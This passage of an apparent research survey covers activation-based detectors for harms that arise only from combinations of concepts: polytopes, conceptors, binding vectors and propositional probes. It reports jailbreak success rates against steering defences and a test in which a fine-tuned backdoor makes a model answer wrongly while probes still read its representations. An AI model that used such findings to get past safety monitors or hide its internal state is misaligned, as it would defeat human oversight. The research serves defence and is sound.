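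Indirect wording remained difficult. On a synthetic task in which rules matched the colours of train carriages to national flags, the Llama system's accuracy fell from 75% to 63% when phrases like "colored like a tomato" replaced the names of colours. Euphemisms for violence or drugs could lower a harm detector's accuracy in the same way.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) applied rules directly to features of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept 134 features that responded to meaningful words and tested different rules on indirectly worded harmful prompts from BeaverTails and on harmless questions.

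| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| at least 8 features fire in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| at least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| all 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), for comparison | 39.2% | 0% |

An OR rule accumulates false positives quickly, as the first row shows. If the features fired independently, each would need to fire on only 1.8% of harmless prompts to produce a 91.2% false-positive rate. Counting features worked better, but every feature responded to several categories of harm, so these rules did not combine distinct safety dimensions. The features also came from the model's first block, where activations mostly reflect simple properties of the text.

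Evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Scherbakov and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which the autoencoders did worse than simpler methods or failed to recover a model's true features. Anton Korznikov, the lead author of one study, also co-wrote the concept-vector paper. Another of the studies is a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave the research lower priority after negative results on practical tasks. Other groups are still looking for uses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), for example, trains the autoencoder only on safe prompts, assuming that similar inputs use a small part of its dictionary of features.

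When a developer can already name the parts of a combined harm, training a detector for each part seems safer than using sparse autoencoders, which may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to list.

### What a rule leaves out

Someone has to foresee each harmful combination. GAVEL's 23 concepts form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples, and the 1,036 concept vectors form 536,130 pairs. Most of these combinations are harmless, so a system can't flag them all, and nobody can review that many pairs by hand.

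Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool that uses a language model to write the concepts, training texts and rules for a harm once a person has described it. On samples from existing safety datasets, its rules caught 76% of phishing examples and between 91% and 98% of examples of political risk, racism and homophobia. The researchers give no false-positive rates for this test.

A record of which concepts are present also doesn't show how they are related. Helff and colleagues illustrate their system with the rule that "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" together mean the Golden Gate Bridge. The rule would wrongly match a sentence about the Bay Bridge, which is also in San Francisco. Adding a concept for the Bay Bridge would fix that case, but if a sentence mentioned both bridges and said one was closed, the record still wouldn't show which one.

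In harm detection, the missing information is often who does what to whom, as in the example of the former partner's address. A user might paste in a threatening letter from a fake tax office and ask for a summary to show the police. If the threat detector responds to the quoted threats, the tax-scam rule fires as it would on a request to write the letter.

The record also discards order. Suppose a user asks about income tax and, an hour later in the same conversation, asks for a threatening speech for the villain of a play. Both concepts are in the record, so the rule fires. A shorter window would avoid this mistake, but it could miss a romance scam in which the model gains somebody's trust over weeks before asking for money.

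## Safe regions bounded by several constraints

Instead of writing a rule for each harmful combination, as GAVEL requires, a developer can collect prompts labelled safe or unsafe and train a program to find several linear constraints at once. Each constraint has a direction p and a threshold t, and a prompt counts as safe only if its activation h satisfies all K of them:

p₁·h ≤ t₁, p₂·h ≤ t₂, …, p_K·h ≤ t_K

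The region where all the constraints hold is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides called *facets*. An activation that crosses any facet counts as unsafe, so a polytope amounts to several linear detectors joined by OR.

Two facets are enough for the two-allergy example, where one direction fails. As before, a and b stand for a peanut recipe and a peanut allergy, and c and d for a milk recipe and a milk allergy. The constraints are a + b ≤ 1.5 and c + d ≤ 1.5.

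| Prompt | a + b | c + d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| peanut biscuits, peanut allergy | 2 | 0 | harmful |
| milkshake, milk allergy | 0 | 2 | harmful |
| peanut biscuits and a milkshake, no allergies | 1 | 1 | fine |
| plain rice, both allergies | 1 | 1 | fine |
| peanut biscuits, milk allergy only | 1 | 1 | fine |

This works even if the model's activations contain no interaction terms, as long as the four concepts shift the activations in independent directions. Two facets are also enough for the driving example, where a plan is harmful if exactly one of "keep left" and "Britain" is true. The constraints are a − b ≤ 0.5 and b − a ≤ 0.5.

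### How many facets a set of harms needs

With n yes-or-no concepts there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Facets can cut off any selection of harmful corners. *On the extension complexity of polytopes separating subsets of the Boolean cube* (2021) gives a simple construction with one facet per harmful corner. If the only harmful combination of three concepts is "A and B but not C", for example, the facet is

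(1 − a) + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1

The left side counts the concepts on which a prompt differs from the harmful corner, so it is 0 at that corner and at least 1 everywhere else.

For ten concepts, this construction could need up to 1,024 facets. *Lower Bounds on the Sizes of Integer Programs Without Additional Variables* (2013) cites a proof that half as many, 512, are always enough. Some patterns need all 512, such as the pattern where a prompt is safe only if it contains an odd number of the concepts.

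Real harms are unlikely to follow that pattern, but the number of facets can still grow with the number of harmful combinations. Ten foods, each dangerous only with its own allergy, need at least ten facets. A facet that cut off two of the harmful pairs would also cut off a harmless pair, one food with the other food's allergy, for the same reason that one direction fails on two allergies. Combinations that share a concept can need fewer facets. If A is harmful with either B or C, the single facet 2a + b + c ≤ 2.5 excludes both harmful pairs and still allows B and C together.

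When concepts are graded, a polytope can't always separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, however many facets it has. A polytope contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so one that includes two safe points also includes any unsafe point between them. In the earlier example, where harm requires both strengths to be above 0.5, the harmful prompt (0.6, 0.6) is halfway between the harmless prompts (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1).

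A nonlinear step before the facets can overcome this limitation. Suppose a program first computes f₁ = max(0, a) and f₂ = max(0, a − b). If the strengths a and b are never negative, f₁ − f₂ equals the smaller of a and b, which is 0.6 for the harmful prompt and 0.2 for each harmless one. The single facet f₁ − f₂ ≤ 0.5 then classifies all three prompts correctly.

### The Safety Polytope method

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) trains polytopes on the activations of three open models: Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B. Its Safety Polytope method includes a nonlinear step of this kind, a *concept encoder* that turns each activation h into a list f of 16,384 features. The encoder has the same form as the first half of a sparse autoencoder, and the facets apply to f instead of h. Training fits the encoder and the facets together, again with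 a penalty that keeps most features near zero.

The training objective treats safe and unsafe texts differently. A safe text has to satisfy every facet with some margin m to spare, while an unsafe text only has to cross the one facet z that the program has assigned to it:

loss for a safe text = sum over all facets k of max(0, m + p_k·f − t_k)

loss for an unsafe text = max(0, m − p_z·f + t_z)

In the example with two allergy facets, the margin is 0.5. The prompt about peanut biscuits and a peanut allergy scores 0.5 above the peanut threshold and 1.5 below the milk threshold. The loss is 0 if the program assigns the prompt to the peanut facet, but 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 if it assigns the prompt to the milk facet. In the second case, training will start to move the milk facet towards a harm that the peanut facet already covers.

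The program first assigns each unsafe text to the facet it crosses by the most. It then moves some texts at random to other facets they also cross, so that one facet doesn't end up with nearly all of them. It stops once the assignments are varied enough, but with 50 facets, an even spread over about seven would meet the target. This low target may be one reason Chen and colleagues found that many facets stayed inactive.

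The labels mark each text only as safe or unsafe, yet some facets came to specialise in particular harms. Chen and colleagues measured how much each facet's score reveals about each of the 14 categories in BeaverTails. Without the encoder, a single facet could be almost the best indicator for eight categories at once, but strong associations were more isolated when the encoder was used. In texts about child abuse, one facet reacted mainly to bullying, another to sexual content and another to kidnapping.

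These associations are relative to the best facet for each category, so they don't measure how accurately any facet identifies its category. Together, facets for bullying and kidnapping also detect only whether a prompt contains at least one of those harms. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any facet had learned a combined harm.

### Correcting unsafe activations

The polytope can also steer a model while it writes. Before each new token, the program checks whether the activation at layer 20 is inside the safe region. If it isn't, the program searches for a nearby activation that is, and the model continues from there. The search takes 100 small steps and finds only an approximate answer.

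Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of jailbreak, most of them from the HarmBench benchmark. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective HarmBench attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all nine kinds.

| Defence | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 56 | 28 |
| Self Reminder, a prompt-based defence | 1 | 19 | 19 |
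| steering with an ordinary neural classifier | 5 | 41 | 16 |
| steering with the polytope | under 1 | 3 | 12 |
| refusing when the polytope flags a token | under 1 | under 1 | 12 |

The neural classifier classified activations more accurately than the polytope (97% compared with 91% on Llama2) but was worse at steering. When the polytope was used to steer Qwen2, nearly all the successful attacks came from one method that adapts to the model and always worked. Each of the other eight methods succeeded less than 2% of the time.

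Steering barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. However, Ministral often produced incoherent text when steered under attack, so some attacks may have failed only because the answers made no sense.

The last row of the table is more informative about detection, because there the polytope only flags tokens, which the system replaces with "Sorry". This cut Ministral's MMLU score from 63.4% to 28.5%. If the system blocked right and wrong answers equally often, it blocked about 55% of these harmless questions.

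### Whether the data need many facets

When Chen and colleagues trained on all the BeaverTails categories together, extra facets made little difference to accuracy.

| Detector | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| one facet | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| several facets | 82.2% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| ordinary neural classifier | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |

Gains on single categories were sometimes much larger. For animal abuse, one facet on Ministral's activations scored 50%, which is chance, and 20 facets scored 93.6%. But one facet reached 93.5% on the same category with the much smaller Qwen2, so Ministral's 50% looks more like failed training than a sign that the safe region needs many facets. More facets did help with steering, up to about 20 in Llama2 and 30 in the other two models.

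A one-facet detector here is also not a linear probe, because a nonlinear encoder comes first. In the allergy example, the encoder could compute max(0, a + b − 1) and max(0, c + d − 1), and one facet could then limit their sum. The encoder seems to have mattered a lot for Ministral. With steering but no encoder, the average success rate across seven attacks was 51.5%, slightly worse than the 48% with no defence.

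Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, looked more closely at the number of facets by training a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. When the facets of Qwen2-1.5B's polytopes started in random directions, the best number ranged from 5 to 25, and many facets were near copies of one another. The researchers also replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, grouped the unsafe examples into clusters of similar features, and started one facet from each cluster. This procedure produced two facets for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5-9B and 10 of the 14 in Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy in the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B was between about 95% and 99%.

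Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the boundary between safe and unsafe text is simple once the features are right. However, the procedure could hardly have chosen fewer than two facets. It picked the number of clusters with a silhouette score, which needs at least two clusters because it compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The method also counts clusters of unsafe examples, and that number may differ from the number of facets that gives the best accuracy. For child abuse in Qwen2, two facets reached 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for five facets from a random start.

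It is also unclear how much the sparse features contributed. In a separate comparison of layers, two randomly initialized facets averaged 97.2% accuracy on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, about the same as the new procedure. The larger model's activations may simply be easier to separate.

The finding of two facets applies to one category at a time, so it is very weak evidence about combined harms. The single polytope that Uehara and colleagues trained for all categories had 36 facets. The number of facets a dataset requires also depends on whether it contains harmless mixtures, such as peanut biscuits for a child with only a milk allergy.

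High accuracy on BeaverTails didn't guarantee good moderation. On a separate set of 482 prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2 raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Curved boundaries

Uehara and colleagues also replaced flat facets with cones. Each cone has a tip, a central axis and an angle, and a prompt counts as unsafe if its features fall inside any cone. A cone whose angle is 90° from the axis is a flat facet.

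A narrower cone can separate an unsafe point from the safe points on either side of it. In the graded example, a cone with its tip at (0.5, 0.5) that extends 45° to each side of its diagonal axis covers exactly the prompts in which both strengths are above 0.5. It contains (0.6, 0.6) but not (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), which lie about 76° from the axis.

On all the BeaverTails categories together, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat facets reached 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to the unequal lengths of their flat facets' directions, which the cone formula corrects for, so it isn't clear that the data needed a curved boundary. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes another method, which learns several nonlinear constraints and requires a safe activation to satisfy all of them. Developers can learn the constraints from separate datasets and combine them. But if one dataset covers only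 violence and another only privacy, requiring both constraints would again detect either harm, not a harm that arises from their combination.

### Subspaces joined by AND, OR and NOT

Another approach represents each concept by a whole set of directions and combines the sets with logical operations. It uses *conceptors*, matrices that work as soft filters. To build one, a developer collects activations for a concept as the rows of a matrix X and computes

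R = XᵀX / n

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where n is the number of activations and α controls how much the filter lets through. Along each main direction of R, the conceptor multiplies an activation by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 where the concept's activations are large. The operations are

NOT C = I − C

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C₁ OR C₂ = NOT (NOT C₁ AND NOT C₂)

The names suggest the logic of combined harms, but these operations combine directions, not prompts. Suppose that texts with peanut recipes have large activations along a "recipe" axis and a "peanut" axis, and texts about peanut allergies along an "allergy" axis and the same "peanut" axis. The formulas give these coefficients:

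| Axis | Recipe | Allergy | Recipe AND allergy | Recipe OR allergy | Recipe AND NOT allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| allergy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| peanut | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The AND filter keeps what the two concepts share, so a detector based on how much of an activation passes through it would respond to any mention of peanuts. NOT has a similar problem with cancelling contexts. A filter for "lock AND NOT own shed" would ignore the shed, so a prompt about opening a lock would get roughly the same score whoever owned the shed.

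Research on conceptors in language models has focused on steering. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) used them to make GPT-J, an older open model, perform two word tasks at once, such as translating a word into French and giving its opposite. Joining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two steering vectors on all three combinations they tried.

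The AND operation needs concepts that overlap, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found with a small Gemma model in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Political leaning and sentiment overlapped by only about 0.19, so AND keeps little, while views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlapped by about 0.50.

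To test the combinations, they gave the model 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had one answer reflecting both concepts, one reflecting each concept alone, and one neutral answer. Steering with "abortion AND LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of the "both" answer from 0.29 to 0.34. Steering with "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. These results come from the best settings the researchers found, and the topics are political opinions rather than harms.

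The effects of conceptor steering can also come from parts of the procedure other than the conceptor. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) examined a method that applies NOT to an activation's difference from the concept's average and then doubles the result. They built 21 conceptors for traits such as sycophancy, and the largest coefficient in any of them was 0.17. The method therefore multiplied every direction by at least 2 × (1 − 0.17) = 1.66, amplifying the differences it was supposed to suppress. Removing the conceptor but keeping the doubling changed 285 of 480 responses, with no consistent effect on how strongly they expressed the trait.

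NOT also leaves the concept readable, because shrinking a coordinate doesn't erase it. New linear probes identified the traits with a balanced accuracy of 89.3% both before and after the operation. If a developer used NOT to stop a harm detector from relying on a misleading topic, a retrained probe could still detect the topic just as easily.

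## Tracking which concept applies to which person or object

Suppose a father takes codeine for back pain, and his six-year-old daughter has a cold. Codeine can dangerously slow a young child's breathing, so whether a model should help work out a dose depends on who will take it.

| Prompt | Concepts present | Helping is |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking the codeine and my daughter is taking the paracetamol. When can we have another dose?" | adult, child, codeine, paracetamol, dose | fine |
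| "I'm taking the paracetamol and my daughter is taking the codeine. When can we have another dose?" | adult, child, codeine, paracetamol, dose | harmful |

The prompts contain the same words in a different order, so a logical rule based on which concepts are present can't tell them apart. A developer could train a detector for "child taking codeine" as a single concept, but would need another for every other risky pairing of a person and a thing. The developer could instead read *binding*, the link in the model's activations between each medicine and the person taking it.

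### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about two people, for example one in which Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of the two lives in. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, and that each label is a vector added to the activation. For pair number k,

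name activation = content(name) + b(k)

country activation = content(country) + b′(k)

Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. When the question is about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. The labels don't depend on the content, so the first country in the text gets label 0 whether it is France or Peru.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt copied activations between texts in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. When they replaced the activation for France with the one for the first country in another text, the model answered as if Alice lived in the new country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. The answers hardly changed when the researchers altered the position information to make the two countries, or the two names, seem to have swapped places, which suggests that the model wasn't matching names and countries by their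 positions in the sentence.

They then swapped the labels directly. They averaged the activations of the first and second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the first average from the second. The countries' contents average out, which leaves b′(1) − b′(0). Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their labels. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

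| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries' | 0% | 3% |
| names' | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model mix up the two people almost every time, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Labels taken from one task also work in others. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added differences taken from other tasks. Labels from a task about people's favourite foods raised accuracy to 80%, and labels from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%. The original task's labels gave 88%. A developer might therefore be able to learn the labels from harmless text and use them on prompts about medicines.

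Feng and Steinhardt also found exceptions. In a multiple-choice task, a different model stored each option's letter together with its text instead of giving the two a shared label. Swapping attributes also failed when the attribute was a one-sentence biography, because the swap replaced only its first token. This could be a problem for harm detection, where the relevant attribute is often a phrase like "the flat she moved to in March".

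### Why matching labels takes more than a weighted sum

Suppose a label is a single number, +1 for the first pair in the prompt and −1 for the second. The daughter and the codeine can each be in either pair.

| Daughter's label | Codeine's label | Sum | Product | Who takes the codeine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | daughter |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | father |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | father |
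| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | daughter |

The prompt is harmful when the labels match, which is XOR with the outcomes reversed. The product of the labels separates the harmful rows from the harmless ones perfectly, but no weighted sum of the labels can, for the same reason that a single direction can't separate the outcomes of XOR.

A linear probe could still succeed if a later layer has compared the labels and written the result into the activation the probe reads. This seems most likely when the prompt ends with a question that makes the model look up who is taking what.

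### How propositional probes work

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a detector that compares labels explicitly. It turns activations into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They tested it in three steps on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

1. **Find the names and attributes.** There is one detector each for names, countries, occupations and foods. For every value, such as "nurse", the detector has a direction: the average activation for that value at layer 20, minus the average over all values of the same kind. It gives each token the value with the highest dot product, or no value if none passes a threshold.
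2. **Measure which tokens belong together.** A similarity score compares the labels of two tokens at layer 15.
3. **Assemble the statements.** For each attribute, the program picks the name with the highest similarity. The kind of attribute determines the relation, so an occupation always produces a WorksAs statement.

The similarity score needs directions that carry labels and not content. To find them, Feng and colleagues moved the labels of two pairs to their midpoint, which made the pairs indistinguishable. They then shifted the names' activations by a vector x and the countries' by a vector y, and measured the probability of a correct answer. The second derivatives of this probability show which directions in x and y work together to restore the link. Singular value decomposition, which Pan and colleagues applied to safety training, then gives directions u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths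 σ₁, σ₂ and so on. For tokens s and t,

similarity = σ₁²(u₁·h_s)(u₁·h_t) + σ₂²(u₂·h_s)(u₂·h_t) + …

Each term is a product like the one in the codeine table. The 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap who was linked to what.

For the father's prompt, a developer would need detectors for people (the user, a child) and for medicines. If codeine had a similarity of 5 with "daughter" and 1 with "I", the program would output Takes(child, codeine), and a rule could flag that statement.

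### Accuracy on templates and stories

Each test text gives three facts about each of two people: where they live, what they do for a living and what they like to eat. The simplest texts fill in a fixed template. GPT-3.5 rewrote these as one-paragraph stories and then translated the stories into Spanish. Feng and colleagues trained the detectors only on the template texts but used some separate stories and translations to choose thresholds.

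The next table compares the probes with asking the model about each fact. "All correct" is the share of texts for which a method produced exactly the right set of statements. "Overlap" is the number of statements in both the true set and the method's set, divided by the number in either. For example, if the true set has six statements and the method produces five of them plus one wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

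| Texts | Asking: all correct | Probes: all correct | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The result for stories is better than 55% makes it seem, because stories with any error had an average overlap of about 0.78, or roughly one mistake each, and a harm rule may need only one of the six statements.

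Much of the loss came from errors in detecting the attributes. On stories, the name detector found the right set of values 99% of the time, the country detector 92%, the occupation detector 88% and the food detector 85%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 68% of stories, even with no mistakes in linking. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding directions with random ones, the probes never got a whole text right, and the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, which is the overlap from getting three facts right and three wrong.

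The probes had more trouble when a prompt mentioned three people. The similarity score did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third, so just adding a doctor or a second child to the father's prompt could cause errors. Pronoun-like references worked better. "The former" and "the latter" had the same labels as the people they referred to.

### When the model gives the wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Feng and colleagues looked for a similar gap between a model's representations of people and its answers about them. In one test, they put "Always answer the opposite" before each text. In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, to imitate a backdoor.

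| Test | Asking: all correct | Probes: all correct | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opposite" instruction, templates | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| "opposite" instruction, stories | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| "opposite" instruction, Spanish stories | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| backdoor, Spanish stories | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction changed the model's answers but left the probes almost as accurate as before. This suggests that a jailbreak could change a model's answer without hiding from the probes who is taking the codeine, though none of these texts involved harm. The backdoor reduced the probes' accuracy more, cutting the share of texts they got completely right from 26% to 9%.

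The third test used texts that stated the genders of two people in stereotyped occupations, such as a male nurse and a female chief executive. Both methods were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, but the gap was much smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender bias affects both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them. A harm detector based on binding could have the same bias and, for example, attribute a threat to the man when the text says the woman made it.

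### Three ways to look up a person

Later work suggests that matching labels is only part of how models retrieve such links. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They describe three mechanisms:

- The *positional* mechanism looks up a group by its place in the list, such as "the second person mentioned".
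- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's own token.

To tell them apart, the researchers ran a model on two lists and copied the last token's activation from one run into the other, just before the model retrieved its answer.

| | List | Question | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |
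| Copied into | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |

After the copy, the positional mechanism should give "jam", because Ann was second in the other list and jam is second in this one. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which Ann loves in this list, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie".

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for groups at the start and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines all three mechanisms to the answers of a small Gemma model. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities (1 means identical). A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by treating every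 group as equally likely.

"Positional" here refers to a group's number in the list, which could be what Feng and Steinhardt's labels encode. Their finding that moving a token hardly changes the answer is compatible with this, because they changed the token's apparent location in the text. But their main experiments used two or three pairs, too few for the middle of the list to become a problem. If a nurse pastes in a list of 20 patients and their medicines, a probe that relies on position alone might link a drug to the patient on the next line.

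Long prompts may also make binding harder to read. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first group.

Links can also change partway through a prompt. A father might say that his daughter has the paracetamol, then that they swapped bottles. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by operations that changed the contents. Probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not find the complete, up-to-date contents in the final token's activation. A detector might therefore have to follow each change itself instead of reading the final state from one token's activation.

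### Could binding detect combined harms?

No study found so far uses binding to detect combined harms. The experiments above used names, countries, foods and similar facts, so they support binding as a possible method but don't show how well it would work on harmful prompts.

The closest safety work is *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents that choose the right tool but apply it to the wrong person or object. An agent told to "send Alex the latest launch document", for example, must identify both the recipient and the document, and a mistake in either makes the action unsafe. The paper evaluates agents by the person or object they select. This is easier to check than how their activations link concepts to people or objects, but it reveals a mistake only after the agent has chosen.

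Propositional probes would also need an extension for harms in which one person acts on another. In the example of the former partner's address, a detector has to identify who is looking for whom. The similarity score is symmetric, so "user" has the same similarity to "partner" as "partner" has to "user". This is no problem for Takes(child, codeine), because only the child can take the medicine. But with two people, the score could show that both are involved in the search without showing which of them is hiding. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling how people fill different roles, but leave this to future research.

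## Testing detectors on combinations absent from training

Measuring an interaction term requires prompts with both parts, each part alone, and neither. The same prompts can also show whether a detector responds to the combination or to only one of its parts.

### Estimating the interaction

Suppose a researcher writes many prompts of each kind, and their activations at some layer have these averages.

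| Prompt | Average activation | Score along (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| plain rice, no allergy | (1, 2, 0) | 6 |
| peanut biscuits, no allergy | (4, 2, 0) | 12 |
| plain rice, peanut allergy | (1, 4, 0) | 10 |
| peanut biscuits, peanut allergy | (3, 4, 1) | 15 |

The recipe alone shifts the activation by (3, 0, 0) and the allergy alone by (0, 2, 0). The interaction is

mean(both) − mean(A only) − mean(B only) + mean(neither)

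= (3, 4, 1) − (4, 2, 0) − (1, 4, 0) + (1, 2, 0) = (−1, 0, 1)

A standard comparison of harmful and harmless prompts would subtract the first row from the last and get (2, 2, 1), the sum of the two separate effects and the interaction. Along this direction, the harmful prompts score 9 points higher than the ordinary ones. The recipe contributes 6 points, the allergy 4 and the interaction −1, so the detector relies entirely on the separate effects.

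With a threshold halfway between 6 and 15, it would flag peanut biscuits for a child with no allergy.

Adding partial controls to the harmless set doesn't fully solve this for a difference of means. If the harmless set is drawn equally from the first three rows, the difference still contains two-thirds of each separate effect along with the interaction. A trained linear probe could do better by using only the third coordinate, which is 1 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the rest. The interaction vector, (−1, 0, 1), would make a poor detector here. Harmful prompts score −2 along it and ordinary ones score −1, because the interaction partly cancels the effect of the recipe.

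A higher score for both parts together than for either part alone does not show that a detector has recognised the combination. In the table, 15 is higher than both 12 and 10, although the interaction lowers the score. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) found the same mistaken inference in audits of how language models treat people with several marginalised identities. They built 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 combinations of two identities and no interactions between them. The usual criterion, that a combination fares worse than each identity alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. Comparing each combination with the sum of its separate effects wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

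Their formula subtracts the average for each identity, counting people who have both in each average. With two yes-or-no concepts and equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the result is a quarter of the interaction calculated above, so interaction sizes from different papers aren't always comparable.

### Interactions that have nothing to do with harm

An estimated interaction can be large even if the true interaction is zero. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 among prompts of the same kind, and each of the four averages uses 100 prompts. Each coordinate of the estimate then has a standard error of 0.2, so across 4,096 coordinates these errors alone give the estimate a length of about 12.8. A researcher can instead estimate the interaction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and take the dot product of the two estimates. This dot product is zero on average if there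 is no interaction.

Even a real interaction may be weak evidence of harm. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two cues about a user, such as race and age, together shifted models' behaviour by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts. If a recipe and an allergy each raised a danger score by 3 and together raised it by 4, the interaction would be 4 − 6 = −2, but this shortfall could occur whenever two concepts appear together, whether or not the combination is harmful.

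In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found interactions that Llama-3.1-8B did not appear to use. They gave the model sentences stating, for example, that the time from January to March is the same as the time from May to some other month. They then split the activations exactly into an average, a separate effect for each of the three months, and interactions. Every pair of months had a clearly structured interaction, but removing those involving the third month hardly changed the model's accuracy. Control experiments suggested that this structure can arise merely because the months occur in the same text.

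A researcher who finds an interaction between a peanut recipe and a peanut allergy should also measure the interaction between a peanut recipe and a milk allergy. If the two interactions look the same, the model's activations may reflect only that a recipe and an allergy appear together.

Harms that need three parts require eight kinds of prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures how output format, persona and urgency combine by subtracting the baseline and three separate effects from the result with all three. The remainder includes any interactions between two of the factors. To isolate what appears only with all three, a researcher would calculate

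h(ABC) − h(AB) − h(AC) − h(BC) + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) − h(none)

### Matching the wording

The four-part formula cancels any effect that one part of the prompt has equally with or without the other part. For example, if mentioning an allergy makes a prompt longer, and the extra length shifts the activation by the same amount with either recipe, the shift cancels out. But if only the prompts with both parts begin with "How can I", the estimated interaction includes the full effect of that phrase.

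The simplest way to avoid this is to write each prompt in all four versions and calculate the interaction separately for each set of four. Arora and colleagues similarly varied the names, events and dates in their sentences without changing the task. They kept only variations with the same number of tokens, so that the months stayed in the same positions.

Matching also reduces noise, which matters because an interaction takes more data to measure than a difference between two averages. With unmatched prompts and equal noise, estimating the interaction with the same precision takes twice as many prompts per group and four times as many in total.

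### Holding out whole combinations

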